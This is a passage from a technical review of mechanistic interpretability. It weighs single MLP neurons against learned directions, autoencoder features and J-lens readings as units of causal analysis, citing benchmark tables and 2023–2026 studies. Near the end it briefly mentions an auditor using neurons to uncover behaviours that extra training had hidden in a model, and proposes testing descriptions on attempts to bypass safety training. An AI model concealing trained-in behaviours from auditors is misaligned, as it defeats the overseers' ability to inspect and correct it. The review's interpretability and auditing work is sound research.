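The size of this problem depends on how much of the concept's direction lies along the neuron. If the neuron's weight in a direction of length 1 is w, swapping the neuron moves the concept's readout by w² and moves the activations at right angles to that direction by w√(1 − w²). For a weight of 0.99, the two shifts are 0.98 and 0.14, and naming the neuron after the concept is nearly right. For a weight of 0.1, as when a concept extends evenly over 100 neurons, they are 0.01 and 0.10, so the side effect is about ten times the intended effect. The side effect reaches the output only if later layers read the other directions. If nothing in the task depends on D, disturbing D does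 no harm on that task, although it may on other texts.

### Distributed representation, polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers sometimes treat *distributed representation*, *polysemanticity* and *superposition* as synonyms. A representation is distributed if a concept corresponds to the activity of several units. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which would explain polysemanticity.

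A concept can have a distributed representation without any polysemantic neurons. For example, the six neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" could all do that and nothing else. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the two-neuron example, there are as many neurons as concepts, so rotating the axes would give each concept its own axis.

With three concepts in two neurons, no rotation can give each concept its own axis. The best arrangement places the three directions 120 degrees apart, and activating one concept then lowers the readouts of the other two by 0.5. A network can tolerate this interference if each concept is rarely active, and a ReLU can remove it when it is negative. The interference is much weaker in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

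A neuron can also be polysemantic for other reasons. The size of an activation could determine its meaning, so that values around 1 indicate one thing and values around 10 another. A network that has memorised arbitrary facts might use its neurons as parts of a lookup table, without representing any features. Or the neuron might track a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise, such as ordered lists of actions, which include recipes, chess notation and dance instructions.

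These cases need different remedies. A rotation is enough if the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Superposition requires a method that can find more directions than there are neurons. Neither method helps if the meaning depends on the size of the activation. An unfamiliar concept only needs a better description.

### Do features correspond to directions?

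The idea that features are directions goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". The success of linear probes and of steering, in which researchers add a vector to change a model's behaviour, also supports it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, separates two claims that the earlier paper had combined: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly, meaning that their vectors add together and a more intense feature has a longer vector.

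Olah considers linearity the more important claim, and some features may well need several dimensions. For example, if a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week may form a continuous closed curve. No single neuron could represent every position on that curve, because an activation is one number. Multidimensional features would therefore strengthen the objection.

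*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts linearly, from a strong one, that they represent all concepts this way. The evidence supports the weak hypothesis, but researchers have found models for which the strong one is false. The objection depends only on the weak hypothesis, so anyone who raises it has to show that the network represents the concept in question linearly.

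There may also be no single correct list of directions. Suppose a model represents Marseille as the sum of vectors for "French", "large" and "coastal". One part of the network could read the direction of that sum to recall a fact about Marseille, while another reads "coastal" to predict a mention of boats. Listing a Marseille vector alongside the three attribute vectors would count the same activity twice. The features that neuron 1 helps represent would then depend on which part of the network we want to explain.

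The objection's weakest step is from "need not line up" to "misdescribes". A one-neuron claim might be wrong because directions need not line up with neurons, but showing that it is wrong requires evidence that they actually don't. Such evidence is easy to find for coordinates of the residual stream, because the axes there have little special status. For MLP neurons, the question is open and is the subject of the dispute that began in 2026. Some neurons line up well with a concept, such as those that fire when a Sudoku cell has only one possible digit.

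### What is left of a single-neuron claim

Even if all its premises are true, the objection does not refute claims of influence and transmission, because those claims are not about what a neuron represents. In the two-neuron example, setting neuron 1 to another value still changes the output, and 0.36 is the neuron's correct indirect effect for this contrast.

A claim of content fails when the neuron has substantial weight in the directions of several features that the network uses. "Neuron 1 carries C" suggests that swapping the neuron leaves D unchanged, but the swap changes D. A claim of exclusivity also fails, because neuron 2 carries more of C than neuron 1 does. Both claims fail by degree, and both would be nearly true for a neuron with a weight of 0.99.

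Given this objection, a researcher who calls a neuron a truth neuron, for instance, should test whether it also affects properties that the input contrast leaves unchanged. Even a large average effect on the true-or-false verdict can't reveal these other effects.

### Searching for a direction

If the directions don't line up with neurons, researchers can search for them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which does this with interchange interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where", in which the researcher proposes an algorithm first, then looks for its variables in the network.

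For a single direction v of length 1, the intervention replaces the activation vector h on the current text with

h′ = h + (v · h* − v · h) v

where h* is the vector on the other text. This copies the amount of activity along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. DAS starts from a random direction. It runs the intervention on many pairs of texts, compares the network's answers with the ones the proposed algorithm predicts, and adjusts v by gradient descent. For a variable that needs k dimensions, it learns k directions at right angles to one another. In the two-neuron example, the search should arrive at (0.6, 0.8), and swapping along this direction moves C by 1 and D by 0.

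Wu and colleagues report that in one of the original experiments, which involved comparing two pairs of shapes, a simple network carried out the obvious algorithm exactly, but only in distributed representations. *Finding Alignments* also describes a perfect alignment for whether one word's meaning includes another's, but on closer inspection that representation broke down into parts that identified the individual words. A direction can therefore be mislabeled even when its score is perfect. The representation of equality did not break down in this way.

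### Autoencoder features

DAS needs a hypothesis for each variable. Sparse autoencoders instead try to find all of a layer's features at once, without labels. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations f, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

h ≈ W₂f + b₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the sum of the feature activations, so only a few features are active at a time. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Because there can be more features than dimensions in the vector, this method can in principle recover features in superposition, which a rotation can't. To test whether a feature is a mediator, we encode two texts, swap that feature's activation between them and decode the result.

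The most obvious problem is that autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of the compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports this result and adds that the errors are partly predictable from the activations, so they aren't just noise. Whatever mediates a behaviour may be in the part that the autoencoder leaves out. In 2024, Olah gave an example of how much an autoencoder might miss. One with 13 million features had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Anthropic's model Claude also knew about small coffee shops there. Olah estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features.

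The features that an autoencoder finds also depend on its size and training data. In *feature splitting*, a larger autoencoder replaces a feature for cats with separate ones for Siamese, Persian and other breeds. In *feature absorption*, a feature for words beginning with "e" stops firing on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature fires instead. Swapping the "e" feature would have no effect for "elephant", and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of that word. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chats had them.

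Some autoencoder features work very well. One tracked whether sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than the official labels of a standard dataset. More often, though, no small set of features matches the concept a researcher wants. Neurons have the same problems, since a unit may carry only part of a concept or a mixture of several.

### How the alternatives compare

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests how well methods tell apart the attributes of an entity, such as a city's continent and its language. One test gives Llama 2 7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and sets the proposed continent feature to its value for Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same change, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of the success rates on these two kinds of test. Besides cities,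 the benchmark covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

All methods worked on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, so the "neurons" here are coordinates:

| What the swap replaces | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
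| Selected coordinates, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions from DAS, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50% by this formula, since it would fail every test that requires a change and pass every test that requires none. The autoencoder features score slightly below this level and the coordinates barely above it. These methods change the target attribute, but about as often they also change attributes that should stay the same. Only the directions score clearly higher. The most informative comparison is between coordinates and directions trained with the same two goals, where the directions lead by 6.4 points on new entities and 11.7 on new prompts.

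Even the best directions could not separate every pair of attributes. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent these attributes separately. If so, no choice of unit would give a mediator for a city's language alone.

The autoencoder in this comparison had a disadvantage, because a simple classifier selected its features, while the coordinates were chosen by training on the interventions themselves. *MIB* removed this difference in 2025 by using the same selection method for both. Its "neurons" are also coordinates of hidden vectors. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Each is the average share of correct outcomes across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

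| Variable | Whole vector | Autoencoder features | Coordinates | DAS | Best later submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) | 81 (94) |
| The carried 1 in an addition | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |
| A city's continent | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| A city's country | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
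| A city's language | 47 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |

Autoencoder features did no better than coordinates even with equal selection. DAS did best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its features from the target variable. It can use any direction, including the axes, so its lead on new examples suggests that the axes are not the best units here. The weak results for addition may have a different cause. *MIB* raises the possibility that the models have no variable for the carried 1.

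The last column comes from a competition later that year. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training. They warn that such methods are flexible enough to find variables that the model doesn't use, a problem that probes also have. The simpler of the team's two methods did not beat DAS on the carried 1, so it at least didn't produce a high score for every variable. The team submitted no result on that task for the more flexible method.

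These benchmarks are weak evidence about MLP neurons because they test coordinates of the residual stream, where we should expect single axes to do badly. Coordinates still match or beat autoencoder features there, which makes them a surprisingly strong baseline. Learned directions do better than coordinates, but this supports the objection only against claims about residual stream coordinates.

### The subspace patching illusion

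A learned direction can also pass an intervention test for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Unit 1 varies with the input but is not connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but is zero for every input, so only unit 3 carries x to the output. Suppose x is 1 and we patch in activity from a run with x = 5, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and by 0 in unit 2. The patch spreads this difference over both units, so the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched unit 3. The patch changes the output because it transfers some of the variation in unit 1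 to unit 2, which would otherwise be zero.

An MLP has plenty of room for such directions. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, but they write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect, because the neurons' output vectors cancel. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the names in the task with Mary and John. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer:

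| What the patch replaces | Reduction in the logit difference between the names | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the MLP seems to carry almost half of the effect, although patching the whole MLP does slightly worse than not patching at all. If the direction is a genuine mediator, removing the part of it that cannot affect the output should change little, but this removal eliminated most of the effect. For the direction in the residual stream, the same removal lowered the effect only to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing. An edit to an MLP can activate a dormant pathway in much the same way,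 which would explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing shows no sign of the fact.

Wu and colleagues, who include several developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the genuine mediator in the three-unit network also fails the check. The direction of unit 3, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. By their calculation, patching along only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

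However, this number depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of about 0.45. If we scale it to length 1, as a patch along a direction requires, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make the discrepancy larger, but scaling removes it. The illusory direction then passes too, because only one pattern of hidden activity affects the single output, and the active parts of both directions point along that pattern. The three-unit network is too small for this check to distinguish unit 3 from the illusory direction, so it can't settle the dispute.

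Their other criticism is that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the answers, while their own earlier work on a larger model, Alpaca, reached about 85%. They conclude that the search failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share a task, so one that consistently removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Still, the criticism limits the result, which shows that a search can find a misleading direction with a moderate effect, but not that directions with high accuracy are usually misleading.

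Makelov and colleagues also mention another way to describe the MLP result. The layer contains two directions that both respond to the order of the names and whose effects cancel, like the cancelling pair of neurons. Patching only one of them disrupts the cancellation. Patching a single neuron can do the same, since the rest of the MLP may cancel that neuron's contribution in every ordinary run. But DAS is much more likely to find such a pair, because it searches a continuous space for whatever changes the output, while this layer has only 3,072 neuron axes, all fixed before anyone looks at the task.

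### When more dimensions carry more of the effect

Calculating a direction from average activations instead of searching for it can reduce this risk. Shih, Winnicki and Cao did this in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (September 2026). Their prompts made a false claim with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). Models were more likely to answer "purple" when the authority was high. They calculated an authority direction at each of eight layers by averaging the difference in the residual stream between high-authority and low-authority prompts that made true claims instead.

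Swapping the activity along these directions between matched prompts closed 68% of the gap in answers for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for a Llama model and 30% for an OLMo model. Swapping along random directions closed almost none of it. These percentages add the effects of swapping each way between the two prompts, so complete swaps would total 200%. For Qwen, one swap transmitted about a third of the effect on average.

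Shih and colleagues then asked whether more dimensions would carry more of the effect. They chose up to three additional directions per layer from the differences between high- and low-authority prompts with false claims, and tested them on new facts:

| Dimensions per layer | Average share of the gap that one swap transmits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.326 |
| 2 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.836 |

The added dimensions affect the answer on new facts, but there is no evidence that they are specific to authority, so this result does not establish a distributed representation of authority. Shuffling the authority labels and rebuilding the directions 99 times produced two-dimensional versions that all did at least as well as the real one. With four dimensions, 66 of the 99 did. By the formula for comparing a result with random networks, the p-values would be 1.00 and 0.67.

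Swapping more dimensions almost inevitably increases the share of the effect reproduced, because it copies more of the activations from the other prompt. The same is true of swapping more neurons, so a larger share is not by itself a reason to prefer a distributed explanation to a single neuron.

These directions are also less general than their labels suggest. On questions about what objects are made of, directions learned from colour questions closed only 8.5% of the gap, while directions learned from questions about materials closed 57.4%. In another test, with facts about countries and US states, a direction from one set distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in the other, but swapping along it at any one layer had very little effect on the answers. A more accurate label for the directions learned from colour questions would be "authority in colour questions".

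## How far MLP neurons serve as units of analysis

*RAVEL* and *MIB* compared learned directions with coordinates of the residual stream, not with MLP neurons, which are more plausibly natural units. Yet, as Arora and colleagues point out, recent circuit studies had not used MLP neurons even as a baseline. Their paper, presented at ICML in 2026, was one of several that year to suggest that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

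### A circuit for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are" rather than "is", and "The athlete that the managers" by "like" rather than "likes". For each kind, they used gradients to score the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of singular and plural texts. They took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

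They judged each circuit by its faithfulness and its completeness. Let LD be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong form of the verb. Ablating a neuron here means setting it to its mean, and "everything" means all the units of the kind under test, such as all MLP neurons:

faithfulness = (LD with only the circuit intact − LD with everything ablated) / (LD of the whole model − LD with everything ablated)

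completeness = (LD with only the circuit ablated − LD with everything ablated) / (LD of the whole model − LD with everything ablated)

Suppose LD is 5 in the whole model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.8 with only the circuit intact, and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95, and completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

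Faithfulness and completeness detect different errors. A circuit that contains only one neuron of an OR pair is perfectly faithful, but ablating it changes nothing because the other neuron still produces the output, so its completeness is 1 instead of the ideal 0. A circuit must include both neurons to score well on both measures.

When Arora and colleagues scored neurons with integrated gradients, they needed somewhat more neurons than sparse autoencoder features to reach the same faithfulness. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 of the model's more than 400,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Results for two Gemma 2 models were consistent with these, as were results from a search that used no matched texts.

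The comparison was fair to the autoencoders, because whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct could be included in its circuit as a single unit, which can carry a lot of information. But matching autoencoders is a modest standard, since their features did no better than residual-stream coordinates in *MIB*. The agreement experiment also measures only how many units a circuit needs, not whether a person can understand them.

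The figure of 200 neurons depends on the task and the replacement value. The sentences all follow a few templates, so setting a neuron to its mean preserves whatever it contributes to every sentence. A neuron that leads the model to predict a verb and is equally active after singular and plural subjects can be left out of the circuit without any loss. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to choose between two forms of a verb, but not to produce a verb.

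The experiment also provides little information about any one of the 200 neurons, because it ablated them only in sets. If they contributed equally to a logit difference of 4, each would add 0.02 logits, which is no more than the standard error in the hypothetical search of 400,000 neurons. Their real contributions are surely unequal. Low completeness makes it unlikely that a backup outside the circuit can take over the task, but it does not rule out backups inside the circuit, like those in the six-neuron "an" community, where removing the strongest neuron changed almost nothing.

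A small set of neurons can still form a complicated mechanism. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each text and removed the weaker connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably thorough circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Austin

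In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for separate steps of reasoning in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic had earlier found such steps in another model, using units from a separately trained replacement for its MLPs.

Their search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.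 Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

These labels describe what each group does for this question, and some fit the individual neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un". Selecting neurons by their descriptions also makes the circuit more likely to look like the expected chain of reasoning. The steering results help check for this, but they come from one question, and the team chose the steering factor for each group.

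The best evidence about a single neuron comes from neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Scaling it changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions. The rest of the model was intact, so the neuron has an influence that other neurons do not fully offset and that extends well beyond Dallas.

Whether neuron 8079 is a mediator depends on which questions we contrast, as it did for the Sudoku neurons. If we replace Dallas with a city in another state, a neuron that promotes capitals in general should be equally active on both questions, so it would account for little of the change from "Austin" to the other capital. If we instead ask which state contains Dallas, the neuron should be less active and could account for much of the change from "Austin" to "Texas". We could test this by swapping the neuron's activation between the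 capital question and the state question, but not by scaling it within one question.

### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

In October 2026, Cammarata defended neurons much more broadly in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that superposition is the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and took part in the research that first made the case for superposition.

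Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network used in a lot of early interpretability research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data but added architectural improvements developed since the original. Cammarata considers 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version easily interpretable.

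Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the small versions should also have mixed more of them, but they didn't.

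Cammarata has also reconsidered one of the original examples of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way.

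Cammarata's alternative explanation is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron first detects one feature and during training comes to detect related ones also. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

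As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The figure also depends on treating poles separately, since a neuron that responded to the Titanic when its activation was positive and to something unrelated when it was negative would count as two poles with one job each.

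The experiments with InceptionV1 are good evidence that mixed neurons in that network did not come from a shortage of neurons. They matter less for claims about mediation, because a neuron that responds to several features causes the same problem whatever the reason. If a neuron fires on "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", later layers cannot distinguish them by its activation alone. An experiment that compared only texts with and without "diy" would lead to too narrow a label for the neuron.

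The absence of superposition would not show that each concept has its own neuron, because many neurons can represent the same concept even if each represents nothing else.

Researchers disagree about where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is using its full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream also needs compression more than the MLP neurons do. In GPT-2 Small, for example, 36,864 MLP neurons across 12 layers all write to a stream with 768 dimensions. This view would explain why single coordinates did badly in *RAVEL* and *MIB* while neurons did well on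 verb agreement, but Linsefors presents it as a current belief rather than an established result.

In some networks, other units work better than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with principal components, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that older architectures produced messier neurons, but researchers still have to check whether neurons are good units in each network.

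### Dominant roles and weak activations

Goodfire published more detailed measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

To test how much the weaker activations matter, the team first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron affects the model's predictions mainly when it is strongly active, which makes the examples that activate it most more informative than critics had feared. The result doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on another.

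An average over all text can hide large effects on particular behaviours. If the whole 2.9% increase in loss came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would almost quadruple. A weak activation could therefore mediate a rare choice, such as one between two grammatical forms, while barely changing the average. Showing that a neuron's weak activation does not matter for a given contrast requires testing it on that contrast.

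Tigges and colleagues then tried to describe what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones it affects, and grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

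Grouping a neuron's activations by their connections improves on reading the texts that activate it most, because it accounts for what the neuron does as well as what makes it fire. Two kinds of text that look unrelated may belong together if the activation affects later neurons in the same way. But even if a neuron has a single mode for Colorado, many other neurons may share that role.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

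AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judging model is right 95% of the time about passages of either kind. Out of 100,000 passages, it would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't. A description such as "places in the United States" might separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random ones very well. To show that the description is too broad, we would need to test it on passages about other states,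 such as Utah. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the scores OpenAI gave to descriptions written by GPT-4.

In a harder test, simulation, the judging model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the team measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions could undo. On text where the neuron is highly active, the predictions undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, the predictions would lower the loss by about 0.006.

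This result bears more directly on the content of individual neurons than Goodfire's other results do. The test covers one neuron at a time, and a prediction scores well only if the rest of the model can use it. A description that missed an important set of inputs should score badly, provided those inputs appear in the test. The remaining 27% could come from missing inputs or from errors about how strongly the neuron fires. The test also uses the loss over whole passages, so it doesn't measure the neuron's indirect effect on a particular behaviour, which could be negligible even if the description is perfect.

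The results may also depend on the choice of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what texts Goodfire used and argues that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing random words, sequences with new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The objection is plausible because the same coordinate in BERT seemed to have different meanings on Quora, in Wikipedia and in novels. However, the post does not show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on unusual texts.

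### Reading what a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They read a neuron's output vector with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

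Comparing an output vector directly with the vocabulary, as the hackathon team did with neuron 892, leaves out what later layers do with it. The J-lens includes their average effect:

1. Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and some token position, and calculate how a small change there would alter the final layer's stream at that position and every later one. The answer is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian.
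2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts. The result, Jₗ, is one fixed matrix for each layer.
3. Multiply the vector by Jₗ, and then by the matrix U that turns the final stream into logits.

For a neuron with output vector d, leaving out the normalisation, this gives

token scores = U Jₗ d

On average, the neuron's output makes the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring tokens, either immediately or later in the text.

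Because Jₗ is an average, it can miss effects that depend on context. If a neuron's output raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect on "Paris" is zero. Gurnee and colleagues add that the basic method finds only single-token concepts, and that its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that very noisy gradients at some token positions also corrupt the average. A refined version, the J++ lens, computes separate matrices for different clusters of activations and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor results.

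Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why it helps to look at outputs. It contributes to the answer "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since password cracking has nothing to do with the Bible, but its output has the single, simple function of promoting "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name.

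The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of its output vector. Someone who read the output vector without checking the sign would mistake the tokens the neuron suppresses for tokens it promotes.

The claim that the neuron promotes "John" is about content, and an interchange intervention could test it. We could take the prompt about the password cracker, give the neuron its activation from a similar prompt whose answer is a different name, and measure how far the logit of "John" falls. If the neuron carries only the name, swapping its activation between the two "John" prompts should change little, provided it is about equally active on both. The neuron would then mediate the choice of "John" over another name, but would give later layers no information about which John the text is about.

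Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to many unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. It can also promote one word when its activation is positive and an unrelated word when it is negative, since the activation is never both at once. The true figure may be higher if some neurons also add concepts that no single token expresses, which the J-lens could miss.

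When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. Researchers had suspected that each layer might use its own coordinates, in which case a vector that means "John" in one layer could mean something else in another. Shared coordinates make neurons in different layers easier to compare. They also make it easy for a neuron in one layer to duplicate or cancel what a neuron in another layer adds, so a search for backup neurons has to cover many layers.

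### Facts and behaviours spread over readable neurons

Single neurons are harder to use as units of analysis for factual recall. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still understand how the model recalls it. In a hypothetical model recalling the capital of Ireland, some neurons might promote Irish things, some might promote capitals and some might promote "Dublin" directly. Such a division would explain why suppressing a few knowledge neurons in BERT lowered the probability of the right answer by only 29% on average.

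This result supports using neurons as units for interpreting a computation, but it is evidence against claims that a single neuron stores a fact. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" may have a clear meaning and a real indirect effect, yet ablating it would seldom change the answer. Another neuron that promotes "Dublin" might be responding to something else in the prompt and have almost no effect on the answer, so a clear meaning doesn't establish that a neuron contributes.

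Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that activates only in certain contexts. They chose neurons by what activates each neuron and what it adds, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than trained classifiers. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

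Steering a model effectively with a neuron does not show that the neuron causes the behaviour in an ordinary run, as with the smallpox neuron in Qwen3-8B. Comparing a model before and after additional training gives more relevant evidence. Shone and Dunlap report that an auditor used neurons to help find behaviours that such training had hidden in a model. A neuron that changed during training is a natural candidate mediator of the new behaviour, and researchers could test it by swapping its activation between prompts that trigger the behaviour and similar prompts that do not.

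### Sparsity across 23 models

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how the result changes with model size across 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, as in Goodfire's experiment, and found the smallest share of neurons each model had to keep on each token.

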